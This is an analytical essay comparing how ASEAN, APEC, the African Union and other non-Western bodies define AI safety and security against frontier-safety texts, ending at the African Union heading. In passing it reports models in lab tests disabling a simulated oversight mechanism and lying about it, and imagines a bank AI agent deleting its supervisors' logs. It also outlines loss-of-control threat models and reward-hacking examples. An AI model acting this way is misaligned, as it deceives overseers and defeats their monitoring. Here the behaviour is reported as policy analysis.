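# How regional bodies outside the West define AI security and safety

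## Which bodies and texts are compared, and against what standard?

Regional bodies are organisations or forums of states that adopt common texts. Several outside the West, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), have adopted texts on artificial intelligence (AI). In these texts, "safety" and "security" often mean something different from what they mean in documents about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

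Two texts that appeared within four months of each other differ in how they treat AI misuse and loss of control. On 1 November 2025, in Gyeongju, South Korea, APEC's leaders adopted an AI programme for 2026 to 2030 to promote "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all" through voluntary reviews of each economy's readiness, training for workers and officials, and investment in data centres and power grids (APEC, 2025). The programme does not use the word "safety" or mention people misusing AI or losing control of it. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Most of its chapter on risks covers misuse by criminals and other attackers, malfunctions, and the possibility that AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control.

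A trade forum and a group of scientists write for different purposes and under different rules, so the gap between their texts does not establish that APEC's leaders are unconcerned about such things. How much the gap means depends on who wrote each text, how they agreed on it, and what they took the words to mean.

### The bodies and their powers

ASEAN was founded in 1967 and has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam, according to the January 2026 reprint of its charter (ASEAN, 2007). Its purposes range from regional peace to a single market. Under the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, members decide by consultation and consensus and promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. When they cannot agree, the heads of government may choose another way of deciding,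 and serious breaches of the charter also go to them. The charter binds its members, but ASEAN's texts devoted to AI are guides and statements. It also matters which ministers handle AI, because digital ministers meet under ASEAN's economic pillar, while the ministers for defence and for transnational crime meet under a separate political and security pillar.

APEC is a trade and investment forum with 21 members, which it calls "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) take part alongside states. According to APEC's *How we work*, members decide by consensus, every member's view has equal weight, and no decision is binding. An APEC text on AI therefore creates no legal duty.

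The African Union, which succeeded the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, has 55 member states (African Union Commission, *African Union Handbook 2023*, 2023). In the handbook, Macky Sall, the union's outgoing chairperson, contrasted the older organisation's struggle against colonialism and apartheid with the union's work for growth, development and integration. The union's formal powers are far stronger than those of ASEAN or APEC. An older edition of its *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* lets the heads of state decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. They can issue regulations, which apply in every member state, and directives, which set a goal but let national authorities choose the means. A state that ignores either risks sanctions as severe as losing transport and communication links with other members. Declarations, resolutions and recommendations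 are not binding. The union has not used its binding powers for AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes its 2024 continental AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding instrument.

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and since 2024 it has also admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. Its members coordinate on economic and political questions, especially reform of international institutions. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and the declarations from its yearly summits are political statements that every leader has accepted.

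The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is primarily a security organisation. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded it in 2001, and India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus joined later. Its members have concluded binding treaties, including one against terrorism, separatism and extremism, but their summit declarations are not binding. They decide without a vote, and a text passes if no member objects.

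The League of Arab States, founded in 1945, has 22 members and a broad political, economic and cultural remit. Under its original pact, unanimous decisions bound every member, while majority decisions bound only the states that accepted them. Six of its members (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) also form the Gulf Cooperation Council, an economic and security grouping whose leaders must agree unanimously on substantive decisions.

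No single body has an obvious claim to represent Latin America on AI. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States is a 33-member forum for political dialogue that decides by consensus and has no founding treaty. Ministers have also adopted declarations on AI at meetings outside any standing organisation, as they did in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023.

### Soft law and consensus

Nearly all of these AI texts are soft law, meaning guides, declarations and strategies that state expectations but are not legally binding. Parliaments do not have to ratify soft law, and courts cannot enforce it. Officials can still copy its definitions into national bills, funders can ask applicants to follow it, and diplomats can start from its wording in the next negotiation, which may be about a treaty.

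Governments neglect soft law and face few consequences for it. The *Soft law* section of AfricanLII, an online database of African law, lists many African Union decisions, including one with the phrase "Lack of Implementation of Decisions" in its title.

The texts about frontier AI are no more legally binding than the regional ones. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 signed a declaration, not a treaty, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. A regional body's preference for voluntary language is therefore little evidence of how seriously its members take AI.

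A text passes by consensus when no member objects to it. Members don't have to actively support the text (in the African Union's assembly, for instance, abstentions do not prevent consensus), but any member can veto any phrase. Suppose a draft ASEAN statement contains a sentence on loss of control that ten governments support and one opposes. The sentence is removed, and the final text reads as if nobody had raised the subject. An omission from a consensus text is therefore weak evidence about what governments fear. A phrase that survives is better evidence, since every member let it stand, although vague phrases survive more easily than exact ones.

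### How well "outside the West" fits

The label "outside the West" is convenient but not very accurate. APEC's members include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so an APEC text on AI has the consent of the US government, under which many of the leading AI companies operate. The absence of Western governments therefore cannot explain APEC's vocabulary.

BRICS is not a regional body, since its members are spread across South America, Africa, Europe and Asia. It is included in the comparison because its members negotiate common positions on AI and several of them have great influence in their own regions.

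Whether Latin America is part of the West is disputed. Okolo and Raji include it in the Global Majority, their term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. On that view, Latin America, like Africa and South-East Asia, uses technology that others design. But its main languages and much of its law came from Europe, and Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Both descriptions are true, but for AI the region's dependence on foreign models and chips probably matters more than the legal history it shares with Europe.

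The texts about frontier AI are not purely Western either. China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that nominated members of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the nominating governments. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content, so nominating a member did not mean endorsing the report.

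### The frontier-safety texts

Frontier-safety texts are documents mainly about severe risks from frontier AI. Two of them supply the standard of comparison.

The older one comes from the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed there to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. Some of these countries also belong to the regional bodies described above. The declaration defines the "frontier" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm, so what counts as frontier changes as the technology advances. It attributes the substantial risks at this frontier to "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended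 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means, roughly, that a system does what people want. The countries were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

That is the part of the declaration people remember. In an earlier paragraph, the same governments listed human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and called all of these issues critically important. They acknowledged both everyday and catastrophic harms, but devoted their joint work programme to frontier AI.

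The summit also led to a series of scientific reports under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the second of them, the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by the way in which the harm comes about:

| Group of risks | How the harm comes about | What the chapter covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, or misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | Scams and sexual deepfakes; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
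| Malfunctions | A system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Many people and firms adopt AI across a society and its economy | Effects on jobs; effects on human autonomy |

The misuse group ranges from fraudsters who clone a relative's voice to ask for money, which has already happened many times, to novices who get help with a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. A regional text that covers scams and deepfakes thoroughly does address misuse, but it may contain nothing on weapons. Any count of how often regional bodies "mention misuse" therefore needs to count fraud and weapons separately.

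Loss of control is the narrower and more contested idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them against human control. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had an opportunity to do so, for instance with access to power grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

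The propensity could be created deliberately, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice or an obvious mistake. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, and nothing in its training had distinguished this from collecting the coin. A developer can also reward the wrong thing directly. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

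Experts disagree sharply about how likely all this is to end in disaster. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control.

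They also set aside a slower version, called passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control fades without any system resisting it. This distinction is useful for regional texts because a clause that warns officials against leaving decisions to machines is close to the passive version. It would be unfair to ignore such a clause, but counting it as a warning about systems that evade oversight would read too much into it.

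The 2026 edition, used here as the standard, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The narrower scope was meant to complement other efforts, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and was not a judgment that the omitted topics are unimportant. But it makes any regional body that starts from bias or the environment look much more unusual than it would beside the 2025 edition.

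The texts also differ in genre. Independent experts can devote a whole section to a scenario that half their colleagues find implausible, but diplomats who need every government's consent cannot easily do that. The Bletchley Declaration is the fairer comparison in this respect, because governments negotiated it and it still included "issues of control". The scientific report has better definitions, so it makes sense to take the categories from the report and use the declaration to show what a negotiated text can contain.

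A yes-or-no test would be too crude for the comparison, since a passing phrase and a funded programme would count the same. A scale from 0 to 3, the level of mention, separates them:

- 0: the risk is absent.
- 1: the text names it.
- 2: the text explains it.
- 3: the text ties it to an action or a responsible body.

Misuse and control both reach level 3 in the Bletchley Declaration because the governments gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety and named testing and evaluation as the means. Level 3 measures how specific a text is, so it does not require that anyone has carried out the action.

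### "Safety", "security" and translation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) defines safety and security separately in its glossary. An AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. It is secure if it can withstand technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. A model can therefore be secure but unsafe if it is perfectly guarded but tells users how to make a poison. A harmless translation model on an unprotected server is safe but not secure.

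"AI security" also commonly means protecting a state or its people from threats that come from AI. Foreign and interior ministries tend to have this meaning in mind, and it can be very broad. ASEAN's charter lists among its purposes responding to "all forms of threats, transnational crimes and transboundary challenges" under a principle of "comprehensive security". A fraud ring that uses cloned voices easily fits that description. In the frontier-safety texts, the same ring is a case of misuse, which is a safety issue. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the crime while one calls it a security problem and the other a safety problem.

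English speakers do not consistently distinguish "safety" from "security" either. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and threats to national security. Staff of the renamed institute then served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Some languages use the same everyday word for safety and security. Chinese *anquan* appears in the ordinary terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Russian *bezopasnost* also cover both meanings. A translator who finds *anquan* beside "artificial intelligence" has to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice can turn a sentence about faulty products into one about threats to the state, or the reverse. Readers of the English version see only the word the translator chose. The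 surrounding words sometimes make the meaning clear, as when the next clause is about hackers, but often they do not. The ambiguity may even suit the negotiators, because each delegation can adopt the meaning it prefers.

Speakers of Chinese and Spanish can distinguish safety from security, and nuclear experts routinely do. In their field, Chinese uses *anquan* for preventing accidents and *anbao* for protecting against theft and sabotage. The Spanish equivalents are *seguridad tecnológica* and *seguridad física*. AI policy has no equally settled pair of terms in either language.

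The choice between "safe" and "secure" in an English text is better evidence of what some bodies mean than others. The African Union works in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Kiswahili, and BRICS leaders speak several languages that use one word for both safety and security. Counting "safe" and "secure" in the English versions of their texts therefore proves little without reading the surrounding clauses. ASEAN's charter makes English its sole working language, and APEC also works in English, so when their officials write "secure" and leave out "safe", the wording is their own rather than a translator's.

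## What does ASEAN mean by AI safety and security?

ASEAN drafts its texts in English and defines both "safety" and "security" in two guides on AI. The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) covers traditional AI, which sorts data, makes predictions or gives recommendations. The *Expanded Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) supplements it for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code, usually in response to a written instruction. ASEAN's digital ministers approved the supplement in January 2025, as ASEAN's secretary-general noted that August in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025).

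Both guides are voluntary. The 2024 Guide is mainly for organisations that build or use AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", so it leaves out purely military systems. It does not replace national law. It was drafted with reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, so part of ASEAN's vocabulary probably came from Europe. The Expanded Guide is for officials who make policy at the ASEAN level. All ten member states at the time developed it together, so each had a chance to remove any risk it did not want included.

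### How the guides define the two words

The guides list security and safety together as the third of seven principles, but the Expanded Guide defines them separately. Safety means assessing an AI system's risks and reducing them to an acceptable level. The developers who build a system and the deployers who put it to use may decide what level is acceptable, considering the system's purpose.

Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whereas ASEAN defines safety by a procedure that a company carries out. The procedure is sensible for many everyday products. A hotel that buys a booking chatbot can decide that one wrong booking in a thousand is tolerable, because the hotel knows its guests and bears much of the loss from a mistake. The procedure is harder to defend when the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the company. If a model helped a stranger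 make a toxin, the victims would have had no say in what counted as acceptable, and neither would their governments, unless national law gave them one. The Bletchley Declaration also relies heavily on developers, but it at least names the dangers that most worried the governments behind it.

In the ASEAN guides, "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack. The Expanded Guide defines security as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This means that outsiders cannot read restricted information, nobody can tamper with the system or its data, and the system keeps running when people need it. The attacks it mentions include prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Computer security specialists have long used this three-part definition,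 and it closely matches the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The digital ministers use the word "security" more loosely in their yearly declarations. The theme of ASEAN's *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) begins with "Secure". In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the clause on a "Trusted and Secure Digital Ecosystem" covers cybersecurity, data protection and telephone scams. A telephone scam targets a person and need not involve an attack on a computer system, so a promise of security that includes it is close to the "comprehensive security" of ASEAN's charter. Two more of the declaration's ten clauses mention scams, and one mentions AI safety.

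The Expanded Guide covers safety methods that were current when it was published and makes fairly modest claims about them. Developers can have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the higher-rated ones, or have another AI model rate the answers by written criteria. Testers can also try to provoke unsafe behaviour, which is known as red teaming. The guide calls for more research into reliable ways to evaluate and reduce the full range of safety problems, partly because generative systems behave unpredictably. This caution is justified because human ratings can teach a model to convince the raters instead of answering correctly, as in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues described.

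### Six present risks

The 2024 Guide listed six risks of generative AI and recommended a later text on how to govern them. The Expanded Guide adopts the list and briefly explains each risk. The right-hand column below shows where each would fall in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Risk in ASEAN's list | Examples in the Expanded Guide | Nearest group in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
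| Mistakes and anthropomorphism | Wrong medical advice, insecure software code | Malfunctions |
| Factually inaccurate responses and disinformation | False information that erodes trust in reliable sources | Malfunctions or misuse, depending on intent |
| Deepfakes, impersonation, fraudulent and malicious activities | Realistic fakes, phishing emails, identity theft | Misuse |
| Infringement of intellectual property rights | Training on copyrighted works without a legal basis, output that is too close to an existing work | Left out |
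| Privacy and confidentiality | A model that reproduces personal data, employees who type in company secrets | Left out |
| Propagation of embedded biases | Toxic output, stereotypes | Left out |

Half the risks on the list fall outside the narrower scope of the 2026 report. The only one that is clearly a case of misuse concerns deception, and weapons are not included. One risk has "anthropomorphism" (treating a machine as if it were a person) in its name, but the term is not explained.

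The Expanded Guide also says that emerging practices in industry and society already deal effectively with many of these risks, and concludes that the new challenges do not outweigh the opportunities. It values the opportunities at nearly S$6 trillion for the wider Asia-Pacific through 2038 but gives no matching estimate of the harms, so it is unclear how it compared the two.

### Frontier risks "for future consideration"

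The Expanded Guide has a one-page section on frontier risks, section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". According to the guide's summary, these risks are not currently widespread in ASEAN.

The section first separates risks by time and evidence. The six risks in the table are "present-term", with well-documented cases and remedies. Frontier risks are potential long-term effects that scholars have identified. They concern the use, controllability and value-alignment of highly advanced systems, which correspond closely to misuse, loss of control and misalignment in the frontier-safety texts. Policymakers should be aware of these risks so that they can respond to future progress. ASEAN's officials knew of frontier risks and agreed to include them, so a lack of awareness does not explain ASEAN's priorities.

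The guide's main example under "use" is dangerous information. Generative AI could give malicious people access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and could help them create biological weapons or carry out effective cyberattacks. The same paragraph includes larger and more sophisticated scams, and sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. Fraud and deepfakes are also on the guide's list of present risks, apparently because they already happen and could grow in the future. Putting them beside biological weapons blurs a useful distinction between new dangers and growing ones, because a reader could take the whole paragraph as a warning that existing crimes will get worse.

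The guide reports that experts disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control entirely, how soon that might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate. It also says there is a broad consensus that current technology isn't capable of posing such risks. This was a reasonable summary of opinion in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using evidence from before December 2025, though AI has advanced quickly since then.

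The statement still affects policy, because an official who reads that a risk lies beyond current technology has a reason to wait. The guide mentions no event that should end the waiting, such as a test in which a model disables its own monitoring. The closest provision is in the 2024 Guide, which calls itself a living document and asks ASEAN's bodies to review it periodically. Periodic review may be enough if AI changes slowly between reviews.

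The guide's sentence on misalignment describes AI systems that are agentic (able to carry out tasks over many steps) and self-improving, that work without human oversight, and that "pursue such goals" in a way that harms human interests. The passage mentions no goals before this, so it is unclear what "such" refers to. Perhaps a clause was dropped in drafting, and without it the guide doesn't explain where the harmful goals come from. The guide also applies the term only to advanced systems of the longer term, which makes misalignment look like a problem that has not started. But the agent in the coin experiment, which was harmless and could not improve itself, had already learned a goal that its developers did not intend.

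Other passages of the Expanded Guide come closer to the idea of losing control of AI. In a box on the basics of generative AI, the guide warns that systems can "inadvertently learn undesirable behaviours from training data". Under the principle of accountability, it says testing must continue because real-world results can differ from what a system's creators intended. But the same box also describes generative AI systems as not "creative, self-aware, or intelligent" and as only inferring statistical trends from data. That description makes it hard to imagine such a system escaping human control, although loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, does not require self-awareness.

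The 2024 Guide leaves it to companies to organise control of their AI systems. Depending on the risk, a company can have a person take part in each decision (in the loop), have a person supervise and be able to step in (over the loop), or leave people out of the process (out of the loop). This approach is useful protection against passive loss of control, but it assumes that the company can always return to closer supervision, which would not be possible in the scenario that frontier-safety texts warn about.

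Section 2.2 ends with systemic risks: effects on the labour market, threats to privacy, and damage to the environment. It covers the environment in the most detail, explaining that more computing uses more energy, which increases carbon dioxide emissions and water use. The section does not mention dependence on foreign suppliers, which the guide later gives as a motive for building a Thai language model.

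The guide defines safety as assessing risks and reducing them to an acceptable level. But according to the section's closing lines, researchers do not yet know enough to produce rigorous and comprehensive methods for assessing the wider effects of generative AI on society. Nobody can therefore complete the first step, assessing the risks, for much of what section 2.2 covers. The guide recommends continued study. Some of the people worried about frontier AI would prefer caution until the study is done, but ten governments keen on growth were unlikely to agree to recommend that.

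### Which of these risks lead to action?

The Expanded Guide makes fourteen suggestions in nine policy areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. These areas are organized by parts of the AI industry rather than by the list of risks, so readers have to work out which suggestion addresses which risk. All fourteen suggestions are non-binding and are listed under "Areas for ASEAN to explore".

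For reporting purposes, an incident is a sufficiently serious case in which a system fails to perform as intended or causes unintended harm. If an AI agent at a bank in Jakarta deleted the logs that its supervisors use to check its work, it would not be performing as intended. This small failure of control would therefore count as an incident, although the guide never mentions that possibility. Misuse is harder to classify because a tool that clones a voice for a fraudster does what the fraudster wants, so someone would have to decide whose intentions matter.

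ASEAN proposes a common understanding of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents, using terms from cybersecurity and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Reporting could be more demanding for more serious incidents. The guide does not propose a regional office to collect the reports or a new duty to file them. Some companies must already report data breaches and cyberattacks under existing laws, and the guide is meant to avoid duplicating those rules. A shared definition would still be useful because, without one, figures from Vietnam and Malaysia would not be comparable.

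The Expanded Guide recommends that outside organisations test AI systems. ASEAN could develop regional benchmarks for safety, fairness and performance and agree on a list of preferred testing tools. The benchmarks should reflect the region's languages, cultures and values. Language matters for safety because a test in English reveals little about what a chatbot will tell someone who writes in Khmer. Common benchmarks would also spare companies from repeating tests in each country.

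The guide's example of a testing tool is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It puts questions to a language model and scores the answers, and it automates red teaming by generating prompts designed to draw out inappropriate content. This is a sound way to find offensive or biased answers. Developers of frontier AI also test whether a model could help a novice with a biological weapon or would switch off monitoring in the middle of a task. The guide's section on testing contains no request for such tests. "Testing" therefore has a different meaning in the guide than in the Bletchley Declaration, although it is a main instrument of safety in both.

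The guide's security section suggests that ASEAN share good practice on rewarding people who find and report flaws, spread knowledge about attacks and defences among authorities, companies and researchers, and set guidelines for building security into systems from the start. These suggestions mostly concern attacks on AI systems, but the guidelines are also meant to consider "frontier risks related to security", such as phishing messages and computer code written by AI. No other suggestion in the nine policy areas uses the term "frontier risks". Cyberattacks therefore appear in the practical part of the guide as well as on its page on future risks, though in one of their milder forms.

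The regional guide on responsible business has a separate area for safety and alignment research. It acknowledges that experts still debate how to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems and that safety research must continue. ASEAN's role is to bring researchers together, help identify regional priorities, and encourage exchanges among AI safety institutes and similar national bodies. The guide provides no funding for this work and names no particular research problem. A country without such an institute could follow the exchanges but would have little to contribute to them.

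Other areas deal with familiar harms. ASEAN could promote digital watermarks and records of where content came from to counter deepfakes. The guide rightly describes these tools as imperfect because people can alter or remove them. Training courses would prepare workers for changes in their jobs, and closer cooperation among data protection authorities would help protect privacy. The risks in section 2.2 score as follows on the scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a text ties a risk to an action or a responsible body.

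| Risk in section 2.2 | Action elsewhere in the Expanded Guide | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Information about weapons | None specific to it | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | Guidelines that consider phishing and code written by AI, sharing of knowledge about attacks | 3 |
| Scams and deepfakes | Watermarks and records of origin, public education | 3 |
| Loss of control | None specific to it | 2 |
| Misalignment | Exchange of research on safety and alignment | 3, but only just |
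| Job losses | Training for workers | 3 |
| Privacy | A common approach to personal data | 3 |
| Environmental damage | Mentioned only as one dimension of research | 2 |

ASEAN's own plans do not cover weapons or control of AI systems, but parts of its guide could help a careful reader with them indirectly. The guide recommends, in general terms, filters on a model's input and output. These could block instructions for a nerve agent as well as insults, but a company that followed the guide would not learn that it should check whether they do. On accountability, the guide suggests following the Hiroshima Process code of conduct "where relevant and useful". This is a voluntary code that the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI.

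ASEAN's division of work between pillars may be part of the reason. The Centre for International Law's *CIL ASEAN News Update* (2025) outlines the chair's statement from the 47th summit, in October 2025, which puts nuclear and chemical weapons under the political and security pillar. The digital ministers, who approved the guide, belong to the economic pillar. They can therefore act on watermarks or software flaws with their own staff, but would need colleagues from another pillar to act on weapons information. Military AI, which the 2024 Guide leaves out, also falls to those colleagues. The defence ministers met a few days after the summit and adopted their own texts, including a declaration on "Unity for Security and Prosperity".

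### The AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, at the 47th summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). In the opening recital, they reaffirmed a shared interest in the potential of AI "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025).

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, was the network's main promoter. According to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from MyDIGITAL, an agency under the Malaysian digital ministry, the digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and the ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. The release lists the network among Malaysia's "Priority Economic Deliverables". A government concerned mainly about national security would more likely have given such a project to its interior or defence ministry.

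Participation in the ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding. CADE Project's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, written with civil-society groups in mind, describes a network meant to share knowledge, coordinate research across disciplines, and support national and regional safeguards. The network serves two existing groups, the senior digital officials and the Working Group on AI Governance, and does not rank above them. Ministers still had to decide how it would operate and who would pay for it. The declaration names civil society, universities, and companies among the network's partners.

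CADE Project's summary of ASEAN's AI safety network lists misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms, and uneven technical capacity among member states as risks, but not loss of control. It also doesn't list model testing among the network's functions, which sets the network apart from a national institute that examines frontier models before release. AI does not cause uneven capacity, but a government without trained staff cannot check the AI systems that its hospitals or banks buy. For several ASEAN members, this is probably the most pressing safety problem. Training officials helps because a country cannot test or regulate systems that none of its officials understand, but it does not change what models developed abroad can do.

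The network's place in the hierarchy became clearer in January 2026, when the digital ministers promised in the eighth clause of the Hanoi declaration to strengthen "collective safety efforts". The Working Group on AI Governance would lead, with the network as one of the mechanisms supporting it. The ministers' examples of how ASEAN would address the opportunities and risks of AI were sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring real-life uses, and setting up sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. All of these are ways to adopt AI. Only the sandboxes have an obvious connection with safety, and companies usually value them for the freedom they allow. Elsewhere in the declaration the ministers call AI a new form of "essential infrastructure" and compare it with the networks that connect the region. On that view, safety mostly means making the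 infrastructure dependable.

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the country would host the network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Progress after that was slow. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) had pointed to a launch in 2026. By 18 July of that year, nine months after the leaders adopted their declaration, the network had a host city and a set of tasks but did not yet formally exist. In a speech in Shanghai that day, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), promised that it would be "formally established within this year". Kao called it the first AI safety network in the world with a region's endorsement, but mentioned no test, standard or research project that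 it had completed. A text on cooperation with ASEAN from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists a partnership programme for the network that focuses on capacity building.

In the same speech, Kao told the meeting that despite differing national interests, there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is the strongest statement on human control in any of these ASEAN sources, and it goes well beyond the Expanded Guide, which treats control as a subject of scientific debate. If ASEAN's governments agreed that AI must not surpass humans, they would have to oppose the stated aims of several leading AI companies, and none of their joint texts does so. Unlike a declaration, a secretary-general's speech does not need every member's approval. The remark shows that the idea is respectable in ASEAN's diplomacy, but it is weaker evidence of agreement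 than a negotiated clause would be.

Like governments in the region, AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, treats AI safety as safe adoption. In Okolo's (2025) report for the Brookings Institution, it describes its aim as minimising the risks of AI adoption while helping societies to adopt AI safely. On this view, danger arises mainly when a society adopts a technology, and buyers, regulators and teachers are responsible for much of the work of preventing it. The frontier-safety texts focus on an earlier stage, when a developer trains a model and decides whether to release it. Both stages matter, but only adoption takes place in every ASEAN country.

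### The digital economy agreement and the summits of 2026

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a treaty on digital trade and related rules. Members had concluded negotiations by July 2026, when ASEAN (2026) welcomed the result after the foreign ministers' meetings with partner countries. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) reports that they signed the agreement on 14 November. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the talks had taken several years and that the pact reflected the members' differing states of readiness.

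The agreement matters here because it is legally binding, unlike the guides and the network. In the July speech, Kao linked it to "cooperation in emerging technologies", particularly AI, which would prepare the way for regulation that keeps pace with the technology. MyDIGITAL likewise linked it to cooperation among members in building safe and secure AI systems. Neither description includes an obligation to test a model, limit its use or report an accident. A duty to cooperate demands little, because a state can meet it by attending meetings and exchanging information, and a breach would be hard to prove. The more immediate effect may be to give officials a digital trade treaty to which they can add a protocol on AI, which would be easier than negotiating a new treaty.

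AI appears chiefly as a tool for small businesses in ASEAN's 2026 summit texts. The Philippines chaired ASEAN that year and hosted the 48th summit in Cebu on 8 May. ASEAN (2026) issued the chair's statement from the summit on behalf of the member states. The leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub" to help micro, small and medium enterprises use AI, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). Kao announced plans for a leaders' declaration at the 49th summit in November on using AI to help these firms grow, with an action plan and a skills programme.

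Small firms are a sensible subject for a regional body to choose. They lack the staff to judge AI products themselves, and a bad choice that a large company would hardly notice could ruin a small shop. Still, leaders have few chances each year to adopt a declaration in their own name. ASEAN's leaders adopted one on AI safety in 2025, and the plan for 2026 was to adopt one on AI-powered growth.

*India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (IANS, 2026) reports that India and ASEAN, at one of the bloc's November meetings with partner countries, committed to using AI responsibly and ethically in managing disasters. The intended uses were assessing risks, giving early warning and coordinating the response. Here "risk" means floods and earthquakes, and AI helps protect people from them. In a region with so many typhoons and volcanoes, this use could save more lives in the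 near term than any rule about AI itself.

Malaysia's contribution was nearer to AI safety in the usual sense. In Manila, it called on ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards against emerging digital risks, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). This was one government's request, and the other members did not have to endorse it. Singapore, the next country to take the chair, has described its plans in terms of growth. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, intends to build on the Philippine work with small firms, and that the plans include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders.

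## What does the African Union mean by AI safety and security?

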